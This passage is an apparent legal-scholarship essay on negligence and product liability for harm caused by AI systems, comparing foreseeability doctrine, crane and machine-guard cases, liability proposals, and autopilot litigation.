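Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, want courts to count those benefits by adding a term U for the economic and social usefulness of AI. A developer would then be in breach only if PL > B + U. If U were $4 million in the example, B + U would be $6 million and the developer could omit the safeguard without being in breach.

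Whether this is sensible depends on what U measures. A safeguard that made the system refuse many harmless requests would make it less useful, but that loss is a drawback of the safeguard and arguably belongs in B already. If U is instead the value of the whole system, the developer of a very useful product could leave out a cheap safeguard that no user would have noticed.

### When a later act relieves the developer

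In disputes over misuse, another person's act usually comes between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Lawyers call that act a superseding cause if it was so unexpected that it relieves the developer of liability.

Courts once treated deliberate wrongdoing almost automatically as a superseding cause, which frees the earlier negligent party from liability. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway negligently derailed a tank car, petrol ran into a street, and a man's match ignited it. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had struck the match to light a cigar, but not if he had lit the petrol on purpose, although the railway's own conduct was the same either way.

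Most courts now apply the ordinary foreseeability test to a later act, even a criminal one. *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980) applied the test broadly. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site. The impact threw a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid, and he caught fire. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen the accident when it failed to secure the site, because a defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an accident would happen.

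A crime is least likely to relieve a defendant of liability when the defendant's job was to guard against it. Judge Richard Posner gives the example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape. If the tiger mauls someone, the zoo cannot call it a superseding cause, because the cage was there to prevent maulings. Likewise, if a chatbot's developer was negligent in leaving out a check on requests for dangerous mixtures, a tenant who asks for such a mixture to poison her flatmate is the kind of person the check was meant to stop. The developer could still escape liability if a reasonable company would not have built the check, because it would not have been negligent.

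Some courts treat borderline cases as unforeseeable when the later act was a crime. In 2002, for example, a Massachusetts court held that the state was not liable for paroling a murderer who went on to shoot a police officer.

Kowert concludes that the doctrine of superseding cause will not fully shield AI developers and is disappearing, partly because courts applying comparative fault have less need of a rule that lets minor wrongdoers escape liability. "Disappearing" is too strong, because at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still recognised superseding causes when the US Supreme Court considered the matter in 1996. But the doctrine now adds little to the usual test of foreseeability. In one of Kowert's hypothetical cases, a driver swerves at a self-driving car for fun, and the car avoids him by hitting a third vehicle. A court would probably ask whether the developer should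 have expected people to play such games, much as it asks whether a manufacturer should have expected an operator to misuse its machine.

### How closely to describe the harm

Both sides in the stove case could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the fire was foreseeable, because the answer depends on how specifically the risk is described. The description that the court adopts often decides the case. The resident's lawyer will describe the risk in general terms, as the risk that an AI agent may injure someone, which is plainly foreseeable. California does the same in its suit against OpenAI when it alleges that an attack by AI agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The developer's lawyer will describe the exact chain of events and argue that nobody could foresee that this agent would light this stove that night.

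Foreseeability cannot depend on either a very general or a very detailed description of the injury. Almost any product may injure someone, so the general description would make nearly every injury foreseeable. The detailed description would make hardly any injury foreseeable, because every accident is unique when described in enough detail.

The flaming rat case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), is a good guide to the middle ground. As Rane tells it, a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with petrol in a room where a gas heater was burning. A rat hiding in one of the machines ran out with its fur soaked in petrol, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because a reasonable person would expect an explosion from using petrol near a flame.

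Rane concludes that if developers know their models behave erratically, erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk whatever form it takes. This needs some qualification, because petrol near a flame threatens one well-known kind of harm, whereas "erratic behaviour" could lead to almost anything. A court would again be left with a description of the risk broad enough to fit every injury. The analogy works better if we consider what the system controls, since an agent connected to a stove can start a fire but one that only books restaurants probably can't.

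Another way to find the right level of detail is to start from the precaution. The developer could have made its agent ask the resident before turning on a heating element. That would have prevented the fire whatever led the agent to turn on the stove, so the developer needed to foresee only that the agent might turn it on at a dangerous time. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, supports this approach by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

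The developer's claim that no one could have predicted this fire also looks weaker when many people use the product. Suppose an agent needlessly turns on a stove once in a million nights. A single household would wait about 2,700 years on average for this to happen, but across half a million households the developer should expect about 180 incidents a year, even though it can't know which household will be next. Testing the agent on three million simulated nights before release would have given the developer a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, provided the simulated homes were enough like real ones.

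### The argument that unpredictable AI escapes negligence

Some scholars nevertheless think that AI may fall outside negligence law. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out, in Abungu's summary, that AI models find patterns too complex for any human to visualise and reach solutions that no human would expect. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, how could a reasonable person? Erdélyi and Erdélyi have the same worry about some neural networks, though not about all AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

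1. Developers are liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable developer would have foreseen.
2. Some AI systems behave in ways that not even their developers can foresee.
3. If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, nobody could have foreseen the harm it caused.
4. Developers are therefore not liable in negligence for that harm.

Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whom Abungu also discusses, argue that if no one can list the ways a system might cause harm, no one can know which tests and safeguards would be enough. They also argue that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the link between a person's carelessness and the injury, which would make the system's behaviour something like a superseding cause. Abungu counts Kowert among those who reason this way, but Kowert reports the idea in order to reject it and thinks *Derdiarian* would defeat it.

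Liability for negligence still requires foreseeable harm, even in states that no longer consider foreseeability under duty, because juries there consider it under breach and proximate cause.

The evidence that developers cannot foresee their systems' behaviour is mixed. In one experiment that Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on ten photographs of wolves in snow and ten of huskies without snow, and the system learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. In another, alterations too small for people to see made a system mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Although these errors look bizarre, anyone who had looked through the training photographs could have predicted the first, and once researchers had published the second, every developer of image classifiers could know that such alterations work. Developers still often cannot predict a particular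 error on a particular occasion.

That does not establish the conclusion, because harm can be foreseeable even when the behaviour that causes it is not. Gabriel Weil, another of the scholars Abungu discusses, would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm came as a surprise. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Both apply the court's reasoning about the rat to AI. Judges would still have to decide how broad a category should be, and they may well disagree.

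The argument keeps some force when the category of harm is new. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that the parts of a complex system may interact to cause kinds of harm no one had thought of. The first victim might then have no claim in negligence, while later victims would, because developers would by then have heard about the first. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a guarantee fund for people who cannot win in court, based on similar schemes in finance and paid for at least partly by the AI industry.

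Benhamou and Ferland's point about precautions also still holds in part. Negligence law doesn't require a list of every possible failure, and the stove needs only one simple lock. A chatbot that will discuss any subject is harder to make safe, since there may be no single place where a cheap safeguard would catch most of the dangerous answers. A developer could then admit that the harm was foreseeable and still win by showing that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

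### Opacity as a developer's choice

Abungu agrees with Weil and Herbosch about categories, but argues that doubtful cases should be resolved in favour of the injured person because developers chose to make their systems opaque. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as the inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers specify how accurate a model should be and let training find the rules, so they give up the ability to explain the result. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward and let the model find how to earn it, so they also give up the ability to predict what it will do in every situation. Abungu argues that developers who gave up these abilities for the sake of performance should not be able to use the unpredictability as a defence.

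He considers three counterarguments:

- **Unpredictability is in the nature of these systems.** On this view it comes from emergent behaviour and from the limits of what designers can know, and nobody chose it. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could make their systems much less opaque if they thought about more than technical performance, and ignoring known risks is a choice.
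- **AI companies invest heavily in interpretability**, the study of what happens inside models. He replies that they are reacting to a problem they created, and that performance still comes first.
- **Everyone in the industry uses these methods**, so using them must be reasonable. He replies that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

The reply about custom is sound, but Abungu should concede more in the one about the nature of these systems. Abungu suggests that developers could use more transparent models, such as decision trees or shallow neural networks. Neither could run a household from spoken instructions. A company that wants to build such an agent therefore can't choose a transparent model, but it does choose whether to release an unpredictable agent and whether to connect it to a stove. A jury can assess those choices without a theory of neural networks, and they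 are enough to justify holding the company to account.

His proposal is narrower than the argument behind it. It covers only personal injuries caused by AI agents that need little or no human oversight, and it changes only the duty stage. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty already, so he would change nothing there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are policy reasons against it, and he would have them accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The largest change would be in states like New York, where judges examine the facts of each case. He would have those judges treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.

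Suppose an AI agent schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In New York today, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent would interact with this hospital's data, and could win before the case reached a jury. Under Abungu's rule, a jury would hear the case and decide whether the developer designed and tested the agent with reasonable care. Since the rule covers both misuse and malfunction, the judge would not have to choose between them before anyone heard the evidence.

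Esper and Keating, two torts scholars, object to removing foreseeability from the duty question, partly because nobody can take extra care against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that the developer could still contest foreseeability before the jury. He gives the same answer to the worry that his rule would discourage innovation.

The rule might change less than Abungu hopes. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Cardozo held that a car maker could owe a duty to anyone its negligence would foreseeably injure, including people who had not bought the car from it. *MacPherson* is also New York law, and a company whose AI agent operates stoves would have trouble persuading a judge that it owed the residents no duty. The harder dispute would probably be over breach, and Abungu leaves the law on breach as it is.

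### What developers can find out and users can't

Developers are better placed than users to foresee what an AI system will do. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people judge a fluent system as they would a fluent person, and so expect common sense from it. When Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop, the model stocked tungsten cubes, which a human shopkeeper would not have put in a vending machine. Rane thinks users cannot anticipate such behaviour and should not be responsible for doing so. Developers can study a system at length before releasing it, but have little incentive to look hard for dangers or to publish what they find. Kolt (2024) similarly calls the industry's underinvestment in safety a market failure.

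The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now release reports on the tests they have run on new models, so Rane overstates the secrecy in saying that they publish no behavioural testing. They still choose most of what goes into those reports, and a developer that documents a danger also creates evidence that it knew of the danger. The rule from the haystack case reduces the advantage of not looking for dangers, because a court can hold a developer to what reasonable tests would have shown. But the victim then has to prove what those tests would have shown, usually without access to the system.

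Rane would therefore shift the burden of proof. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published studies of its system's behaviour, independent tests, and data and code that others can check. This would give developers a reason to study how their systems behave. But the presumption against risky uses is so broad that it would cover much of medicine and all driving, even where a system was safer than the people it replaced. Small developers might also struggle to afford the evidence needed to rebut it.

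Users should be expected to foresee an AI failure when that type of failure is well known. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) report that lawyers in the early cases of this kind said they had not known that an AI system could make things up. That excuse has become less convincing since 2024, as the American Bar Association and several state authorities have told lawyers to learn what these tools get wrong. Restrepo and colleagues also use a simplified physical model to argue that a chatbot can switch from accurate to invented text at a point that can be calculated. Whether or not that model is right, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases has reason enough to check every citation.

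Lawyers have a professional duty of competence and have often been warned about chatbots. A tenant who asks a shop's AI assistant about mould has no such duty and has had no such warnings, so a court would be less likely to expect her to doubt the answer. But the labels on the two bottles she was holding warned against mixing them, so she could have foreseen the gas without knowing anything about AI.

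## Cranes and factory machines: foreseeable misuse by an operator

American courts had heard cases about careless machine operators for decades before anyone sued over AI. Cranes are a clear example because simple arithmetic sets their limits. How strongly a load tips a crane depends on the *load moment*, which is the load's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the crane. A 9-tonne concrete panel has a load moment of 54 tonne-metres at 6 metres and 90 tonne-metres at 10 metres, so a crane that holds the panel safely close in may tip over as the boom reaches out. The manufacturer's load chart lists the most the crane may lift at each distance. An indicator shows the operator how near the crane is to that limit, and a *load limiter* stops the crane from exceeding it.

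Suppose the chart allows 7 tonnes at 10 metres. An operator moves the 9-tonne panel out to that distance, the crane tips over, and the boom injures an electrician who works for another firm.

If the limiter was working and the operator switched it off because the job was running late, that is misuse, and he and his employer will have to answer for it. The manufacturer has a good defence, unless its limiter stopped so many safe lifts that operators would predictably turn it off.

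If instead a sensor had failed without setting off an alarm, and the operator had no reason to doubt the 5 tonnes shown on the display, this would be a system failure. The manufacturer is liable if the sensor was defective when it sold the crane, and the crane's owner may be liable if a proper inspection would have found the fault.

Or perhaps the crane had only an indicator, whose screen showed the load and the permitted load as two unlabelled numbers. The operator read them the wrong way round because his previous crane displayed them in the opposite order. He overloaded the crane, which is misuse, but a company that sells an unlabelled display should expect some operators to misread it. A jury could find the design defective and still assign part of the fault to the employer for not teaching him to read the display.

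### What US crane rules ask of operators, employers and manufacturers

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the rules for cranes on building sites in *29 CFR Part 1926 Subpart CC* (eCFR, 2026). The section titled *Operation* requires the employer to follow the manufacturer's procedures and keep the load charts in the cab. Nobody may require the operator to lift more than the crane's rated capacity. The operator must not treat safety devices as a substitute for professional judgement.

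The operator must verify that each load is within the crane's capacity, and the rules still let him do this by starting to hoist and reading a device. If the reading is above 75% of what the crane may lift at the greatest distance planned, he must stop and confirm the weight from the load's manufacturer, by calculation or in some equally reliable way. The faulty sensor showed 5 tonnes against a limit of 7, or 71%, so the operator who trusted it had checked the weight as the rules allow.

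*1926.1416 Operational aids* (2023), the section on devices as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires most cranes that were made after 29 March 2003 and can lift more than 6,000 pounds to have a weighing device, an indicator or a limiter. Any one of these is enough, so a limiter is optional and the crane with the confusing display could be legal. If the device breaks, the operator has to stop until it works again or the employer provides a substitute, such as telling him the load's weight before each lift. The employer normally has 30 days to repair it. These rules do little when a device fails without warning, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop.

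Subpart CC also has a section on *Design, construction and testing*, but OSHA enforces its rules against employers. Manufacturers are held responsible for bad designs mainly through product liability. Workers' compensation pays injured workers without proof of fault and, in exchange, bars most claims against their employers, so they have a strong reason to sue the manufacturer instead. An OSHA accident report from 1993 describes a carpenter with no crane training who raised a boom into a 7,200-volt power line, killing a worker who was holding the load. The employer seems to have been careless in letting an untrained man operate the crane, but the dead worker's family would probably have had to look for a defect in the crane if they wanted more than the standard payment.

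### Cranes that touch power lines

Gerald Lutz died in a similar accident in Montana in April 1989. He was guiding pipes that had spilled from a trailer while Jim Lees, the crane operator, lifted them. Both men knew about the live line overhead. They laid a plank on the ground to mark which pipes they could safely lift, and called in a wrecker to drag the others away. On the fatal lift, the cable touched the line, and 7,200 volts passed down it into the pipe Lutz was holding. The crane had no insulated link, a connector that stops current from flowing between the cable and the load.

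*Lutz v. National Crane Corp* (Harrison, 1994) reports that the tip of the boom was 13 feet 9 inches from the power line. The manufacturer argued that the cable could have reached the line only if the men were dragging the pipe sideways. This practice, called sideloading, is a recognised misuse of a crane, and OSHA's rules forbid it. Lutz's widow replied that the men had misjudged a distance that is hard to judge.

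The jury valued the claim at $815,400 and put 20% of the responsibility on Lutz. After deductions for his share and for $110,000 in settlements with other defendants, the manufacturer, National Crane, owed $542,320. Montana's supreme court removed the 20% reduction, which raised the sum to $705,400. Montana's statute allowed a defence only for *unreasonable* misuse, and the court held that "reasonably foreseeable misuse is reasonable misuse". National Crane admitted that it could foresee sideloading near power lines. American cranes touched power lines about 2,300 times a year.

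That sentence uses "reasonable" in two senses. A manufacturer can reasonably expect some people to drive drunk, but drunk driving is not reasonable. The court's better argument was that the defence would shift the consequences of a bad design onto the people whom a better design would have protected. An insulated link protects workers when a cable touches a power line, which usually happens because somebody has made a mistake. If such mistakes excused manufacturers from fitting the link, they would hardly ever have to fit one. But this doesn't explain why Lutz's share of the fault had to be zero. Many states apply comparative fault even when the product was defective.

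The court also upheld the exclusion of two pieces of evidence that would have helped National Crane. The first was testimony from Lutz's employer, who was ready to give seven reasons why he would not have used an insulated link, though he admitted he had thought of them that morning. The second was that OSHA's rules did not require a link. The court held that a manufacturer may not assume that employers will leave safety devices unused. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to build, but it leaves a gap in the proof of causation, because an unattached link would not have saved Lutz. His widow's own experts agreed that it was better not to leave a link attached all the time.

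New Mexico's supreme court had decided a very similar case for the manufacturer. In *Skyhook Corp. v. Jasper* (Oman, 1977), an apprentice was guiding a signpost by hand when the crane's cable touched a power line and killed him. The boom carried a clearly visible warning to keep every part of the crane ten feet from high-voltage lines. The workers had a tape measure in the cab but judged the distance by eye. When Skyhook sold the crane in 1968, an insulated link would have cost $300 to $400, and an alarm that sounded near power lines about $700. The court held that Skyhook could assume users would heed its warning, and that everyone involved already knew the danger.

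The same court abandoned this reasoning in *Klopp v. Wackenhut Corp* (Ransom, 1992), after an airline passenger tripped over the base of a metal detector while collecting her bracelets. Trans World Airlines argued that it had no duty to design a security station for "klutzes and total idiots". The court answered that some carelessness is foreseeable from everyone. It overruled earlier cases, including *Skyhook*, that had treated an adequate warning as enough to satisfy the duty to avoid unreasonable risks.

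The power-line accidents support the later view. Lees and the operator in *Skyhook* both knew the danger and tried to keep their distance. A warning helps people who don't know about a danger, but it does much less for people who mistakenly think they are twelve feet from a line.

MacCollum (2007), a safety engineer who examined injury lawsuits for 35 years, noticed that people tended to blame the victims of crane accidents when the underlying cause was often a missing safety device or an unsafe design. His cases all came from litigation, where one side has an incentive to look for defects, so they cannot show how common such defects are.

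### Foreseeable misuse and altered machines

American product law generally requires manufacturers to plan for unintended uses they can reasonably foresee, much as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. People open tins with screwdrivers, so a manufacturer has to make the shaft strong enough for that. New York's highest court gave this example in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Cooke, 1980), where it also set a limit on the rule.

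Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel Parts, a company that moulded beads onto nylon cord. The moulding machine ran only when its safety gate was closed. The closed gate left no opening for a continuous cord, so Plastic Jewel cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. In October 1971 Robinson's hand went through the hole, and the machine closed on it.

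Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen altered machines at the factory, and it had written to Plastic Jewel to complain about the practice and refuse to change the design. The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on the employer. The Court of Appeals dismissed the case. It held that a manufacturer is not responsible when somebody else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". A manufacturer only has to ensure that a machine is safe when it is sold. The court feared that otherwise the manufacturer would have to insure every customer against recklessness.

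Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale of the machine to handing a child a loaded gun. It was the fourth such machine Plastic Jewel had bought, and Reed-Prentice knew that it could not make beads on a cord without the hole. For $200, Reed-Prentice could have fitted the $28,000 machine with controls that kept both of the operator's hands on buttons. A different gate would have cost $400 to $500.

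The majority had reason to worry about a duty with no limits. A company that knows only that some of its customers tamper with guards can do little except build a machine that nobody can alter. But the dissent is more convincing on these facts, because Reed-Prentice knew what this customer would do to this machine and could have refused the sale or offered one of the cheap changes.

Later New York cases have narrowed the protection that *Robinson* gives manufacturers. In *Hoover v New Holland* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014), a farmer removed the plastic shield on his post-hole digger after years of use had broken the shield. He lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter was steadying it when her jacket caught in the exposed rotating parts, and she lost her right arm. The jury awarded about $8.8 million, assigning 35% of the liability to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 30%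 to the farmer, 3% to her stepfather and 2% to the dealer.

The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict because there was evidence that the shield was defective from the start. Engineers had seen it hit the ground during trials but never tested how many knocks it could take. The farmer's share was large because he could have fitted a new shield for $40 in half an hour or less. Under *Robinson*, a manufacturer is protected from a claim about the machine's design if someone removes a good guard, but it may not be protected if the guard could not survive ordinary work.

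New York State courts cite *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, for the rule that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even after a customer has substantially modified the product. This rule fits with *Robinson* because a warning costs far less than a tamper-proof machine. A new employee may also learn from the warning that the machine is supposed to have a guard. In a separate exception, the courts hold manufacturers responsible if they purposely built a product to permit or encourage use without its safety feature.

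An industrial robot could raise all of these issues. In a hypothetical case, a robot arm stands behind a fence, and a switch stops it whenever somebody opens the gate. Parts jam twenty times a shift, so a technician tapes the switch down to save time, and the arm later strikes a colleague. Under *Robinson*, the manufacturer would argue that the technician had disabled a working safeguard. The colleague could rely on *Hoover* and argue that the robot was defective when sold, because nobody could get through a normal shift with the switch working. He could also rely on *Liriano* if the gate had no sign explaining what the switch was for.

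### Is robustness to misuse the manufacturer's job?

In a discussion of AI liability on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that making cars, ladders or knives "robust to misuse" is "not the manufacturer's job", and that holding manufacturers liable for misuse ignores people's agency. The AI researcher John Wentworth disagreed in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), with a three-step argument.

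Wentworth observes that if a product has enough users, some of them will certainly misuse it. In his example, pilots of a bomber kept retracting the landing gear as they landed because its lever was next to an identical lever for the flaps. Blaming the pilots changed nothing, but putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. He applies the same reasoning to deliberate misuse.

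He also argues that making a company pay for harm is not the same as banning its product. A railway that has to pay for the crops its sparks burn will keep running trains if they are worth more than the crops. He opposes punitive damages because they would turn liability into something like a ban. He says liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and he thinks this is usually the manufacturer, because no instruction will make every user careful.

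Under his proposal, AI companies would pay for harm from deepfakes, invented facts and fake reports. They would raise prices to cover the cost and would have a reason to detect abusive customers and strengthen their safeguards.

Wentworth's historical evidence is workers' compensation. Once employers had to pay for injuries regardless of fault, they fitted guards and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell. The example supports his claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer should pay. Workers' compensation made the employer pay, who controlled the training, the pace of work and the choice of machine.

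*Principles for product liability* drew objections from several readers in its comments, who said it treated malice like carelessness. A better lever saves thousands of careful pilots the effort of constant attention. A malicious user, however, can avoid causing harm without any effort, while a designer who tries to stop him faces an opponent who adapts. Victims can sometimes prevent the harm most easily, since locking up an heirloom is easier than making a backpack that cannot carry stolen goods. One reader compared AI with a chainsaw, which cannot detect that its owner is committing a murder. Another argued that a language model is a component, like steel, and that liability belongs with whoever sells the finished product.

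Wentworth replied with a revised proposal, in which the manufacturer would pay the victim and could then recover the money from the person who caused the harm on purpose. This matters most when that person cannot pay. A gun seller would have to insure the public against a mass shooting by a customer. Readers asked whether Boeing should then have paid for the attacks of 11 September 2001. One estimated the bill at about $500 million, and another cited damage of around $35 billion in New York City alone. An insurer would have trouble setting a premium when estimates of a past loss differ by a factor of 70.

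For honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness, Wentworth's argument is persuasive. Two labels on the crane's display would protect every operator who used it, and no amount of blame would do as much. His rule would also support the dissent in *Robinson*, if spending $200 was the cheapest way to save the hand. It does not support making manufacturers generally liable for malicious use. For example, no cheap change to a chatbot would stop a fraudster who asks it to write a letter from a bank. Wentworth's own test would then place liability on somebody else, unless the aim is to guarantee that victims receive some money.

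### Shrestha's test for AI that learns

Shrestha would first ask whether the AI that caused the harm was *automated* or *autonomous*. Automated AI, in Shrestha's terms, follows instructions that people wrote in advance, like a thermostat set to start cooling above 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Courts can apply the default rule for ordinary machines to it. Autonomous AI learns from data and chooses how to carry out a task, and people influence its decisions but don't design them.

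If an autonomous system's own judgement caused the harm, a court would compare the manufacturer's influence with the user's by weighing four factors:

- whether the harm was foreseeable
- which precautions each of them took
- how long each had the system under their control, and how much they trained it
- whether local or industry customs had influenced the system to take risks that people there consider acceptable

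Suppose a manufacturer spends six months training a crane that plans its own lifts and keeps learning from the people around it. The crane then spends eighteen months on a site where operators often swing loads over other workers to save time, and one day it does the same and drops a panel on someone. Both the manufacturer and the contractor could have foreseen that it would pick up bad habits. The manufacturer could have added a fixed rule against lifting over people, and the contractor could have corrected its operators. The time on site counts against the contractor. The last factor in Shrestha's test is harder to apply, because a custom of lifting over workers might explain the crane's behaviour without excusing anyone. The test identifies relevant facts, but two judges could weigh them differently and reach opposite results.

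How long someone has controlled or used a chatbot is also a poor measure of their influence over it. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release, although Microsoft had controlled it for much longer. Conversations with many current chatbots do not change the model's weights, so a customer could use one for three years without teaching it anything that lasts.

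Shrestha's dividing line is also hard to apply. Shrestha classes Tesla's Autopilot as automated and treats a failure to detect an obstacle as a component fault. But driver-assistance systems commonly use trained networks to recognise obstacles, so a failure to detect one can result from learning. Shrestha expected most disputes to involve automated AI because autonomous AI was not yet common. Now that learned systems are common, the balancing test would have to cover many cases that Shrestha considered exceptional.

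### How far the crane analogy goes

A crane operator and the user of an AI system both give commands, so it makes sense to ask of both what they told the machine to do and what they knew at the time. The employer's role is also similar, since a hospital that gives its staff a diagnostic tool without explaining its common errors makes much the same mistake as the company that put a carpenter in charge of a crane.

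Physical limits are also useful for AI that controls equipment or money. A load limiter works regardless of why the operator wants to lift a panel. Similarly, a lock that keeps a household agent from lighting the stove, or a cap on a purchasing agent's spending, works regardless of the reasoning that led to the command. An engineer can test such a limit separately from the model.

The comparison is weaker for systems with open-ended uses. A crane has a load chart, and its manufacturer can study a short list of familiar misuses, such as overloading and sideloading. No chart could list the safe requests for a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan notes that such a model can serve as a speaker, a tool or an agent in fields from commerce to the military.

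Learned behaviour makes faults harder to isolate. If a crane's sensor reads low, an engineer can hang a known weight from the hook and measure the error. A chatbot may answer one question safely and give dangerous advice when somebody rephrases it, so a successful test is weaker evidence about the next case.

Crane operators also have training that most chatbot users lack. US rules generally require employers to make sure crane operators are trained and certified, and Lutz held a licence. Even so, under *Lutz* and *Klopp*, a known danger or a clear warning is not always enough. A chatbot's developer should expect more mistakes from the public than a crane manufacturer expects from professionals, and has less reason to rely on a line in the terms of use.

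Under *Robinson*, a court judges a machine as it was when the manufacturer sold it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of the system and can change it every day. A user who finds a phrase that gets past the chatbot's refusals has not altered the product, so his conduct is closer to sideloading a crane than to cutting a hole in a gate. *Robinson* fits better when a developer publishes a model's weights and somebody retrains the model to remove its refusals. The developer could then argue that it released a safe product and somebody else disabled the safeguard. A victim could answer, as the plaintiff in *Hoover* did, that the safeguard was too flimsy from the start.

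## Aircraft autopilots: responsibility when control is shared

Autopilots are a closer precedent than cranes for AI systems that do most of a task themselves. A crane moves only when its operator moves a lever, but an autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot supervises, and it sometimes returns control to the pilot at a dangerous moment. American courts have decided cases about autopilots since the 1940s.

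### What an autopilot does and what the crew must still do

An autopilot senses how an aircraft is moving and adjusts the control surfaces on its wings and tail to hold a set course. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot, which first flew successfully in 1913, sensed the aircraft's position with a gyroscope and pulled the control cables with an electric motor. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes a more advanced system that flew a US military aircraft across the Atlantic in 1947, on a flight programmed in advance on punched cards. The crew checked the course and the instruments, but had so little to do that they read books and played cards.

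The crew of an automated aircraft still has to watch for other traffic, check that the autopilot is doing what they asked, and take over when it isn't. US certification rules for small aeroplanes therefore required an autopilot that a pilot could quickly switch off or physically overpower. Under official guidance from 2011, the aeroplane must stay safe if the pilot takes three seconds to react to a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, or one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. This reaction time is counted from when the pilot recognises the problem, so it doesn't include the time taken to notice it. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

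The pilot in command stays in charge whatever the autopilot does. Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also makes airline captains responsible for the safety of passengers, crew and cargo.

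The rule makes sense as a chain of command, because two pilots and a computer can't all have final authority. In the terms that Porter and colleagues take from Hart, it describes the responsibilities of a role, but does not establish that the pilot caused a particular crash or deserves blame for it. According to Elish and Hwang, though, courts have consistently treated the rule as settling liability unless somebody proves a case against the manufacturer.

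### Autopilots in court

In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal district court in Ohio considered a collision over Wauseon. On 18 July 1947, an army "Black Widow" fighter flying at 220 miles an hour under what the judge called "robot control" hit an Aeronca Cub, killing the Cub's owner, Walter Hyde, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He never saw the Cub and learned what he had hit only when he got back to base.

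The judge found that the fighter's pilot had not kept a proper lookout, and called keeping one an "unavoidable" duty for those in charge of an aircraft under robot control. At 220 miles an hour the fighter covered more than nine-tenths of a mile in 15 seconds, so even the precautions the pilot described were weak. The US government had to pay just under $20,000 for the two deaths and the destroyed plane.

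*Brouse* is an easy case of misuse without failure. The autopilot held its course as designed, and any pilot would have known that it could not detect other aircraft. The pilot neglected a condition of using it safely.

Elish and Hwang examined later lawsuits together with press coverage, regulations and accident reports. They found that responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines, rather than shifting to designers, even as autopilots took over more of the flying. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet, and the court blamed the small plane's pilot partly for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Courts could therefore fault a pilot for relying on an autopilot or for failing to use one.

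When an autopilot malfunctioned, passengers usually sued the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot threw the aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. Mechanics had replaced an autopilot component the day before. A jury cleared the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the decision and required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, but the rule is milder because an airline with good enough evidence could still win.

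Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs hardly ever win against autopilot manufacturers. A crash destroys most evidence, and electronic faults are harder to trace than mechanical ones. Manufacturers do sometimes lose, as Piper Aircraft did in a case where the evidence showed that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned just when the pilot needed to disengage it.

Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge", who takes on responsibility for what many people did. They want courts and lawmakers to look also at the people who design the software and the controls. The proposal is reasonable, but their evidence for the pattern is a handful of cases and the experience of two lawyers, and it cannot show what manufacturers paid in confidential settlements. The operator also bears more of the blame than of the financial cost. The government paid for the army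 pilot's mistake, and the passenger in *Nelson* sued the airline.

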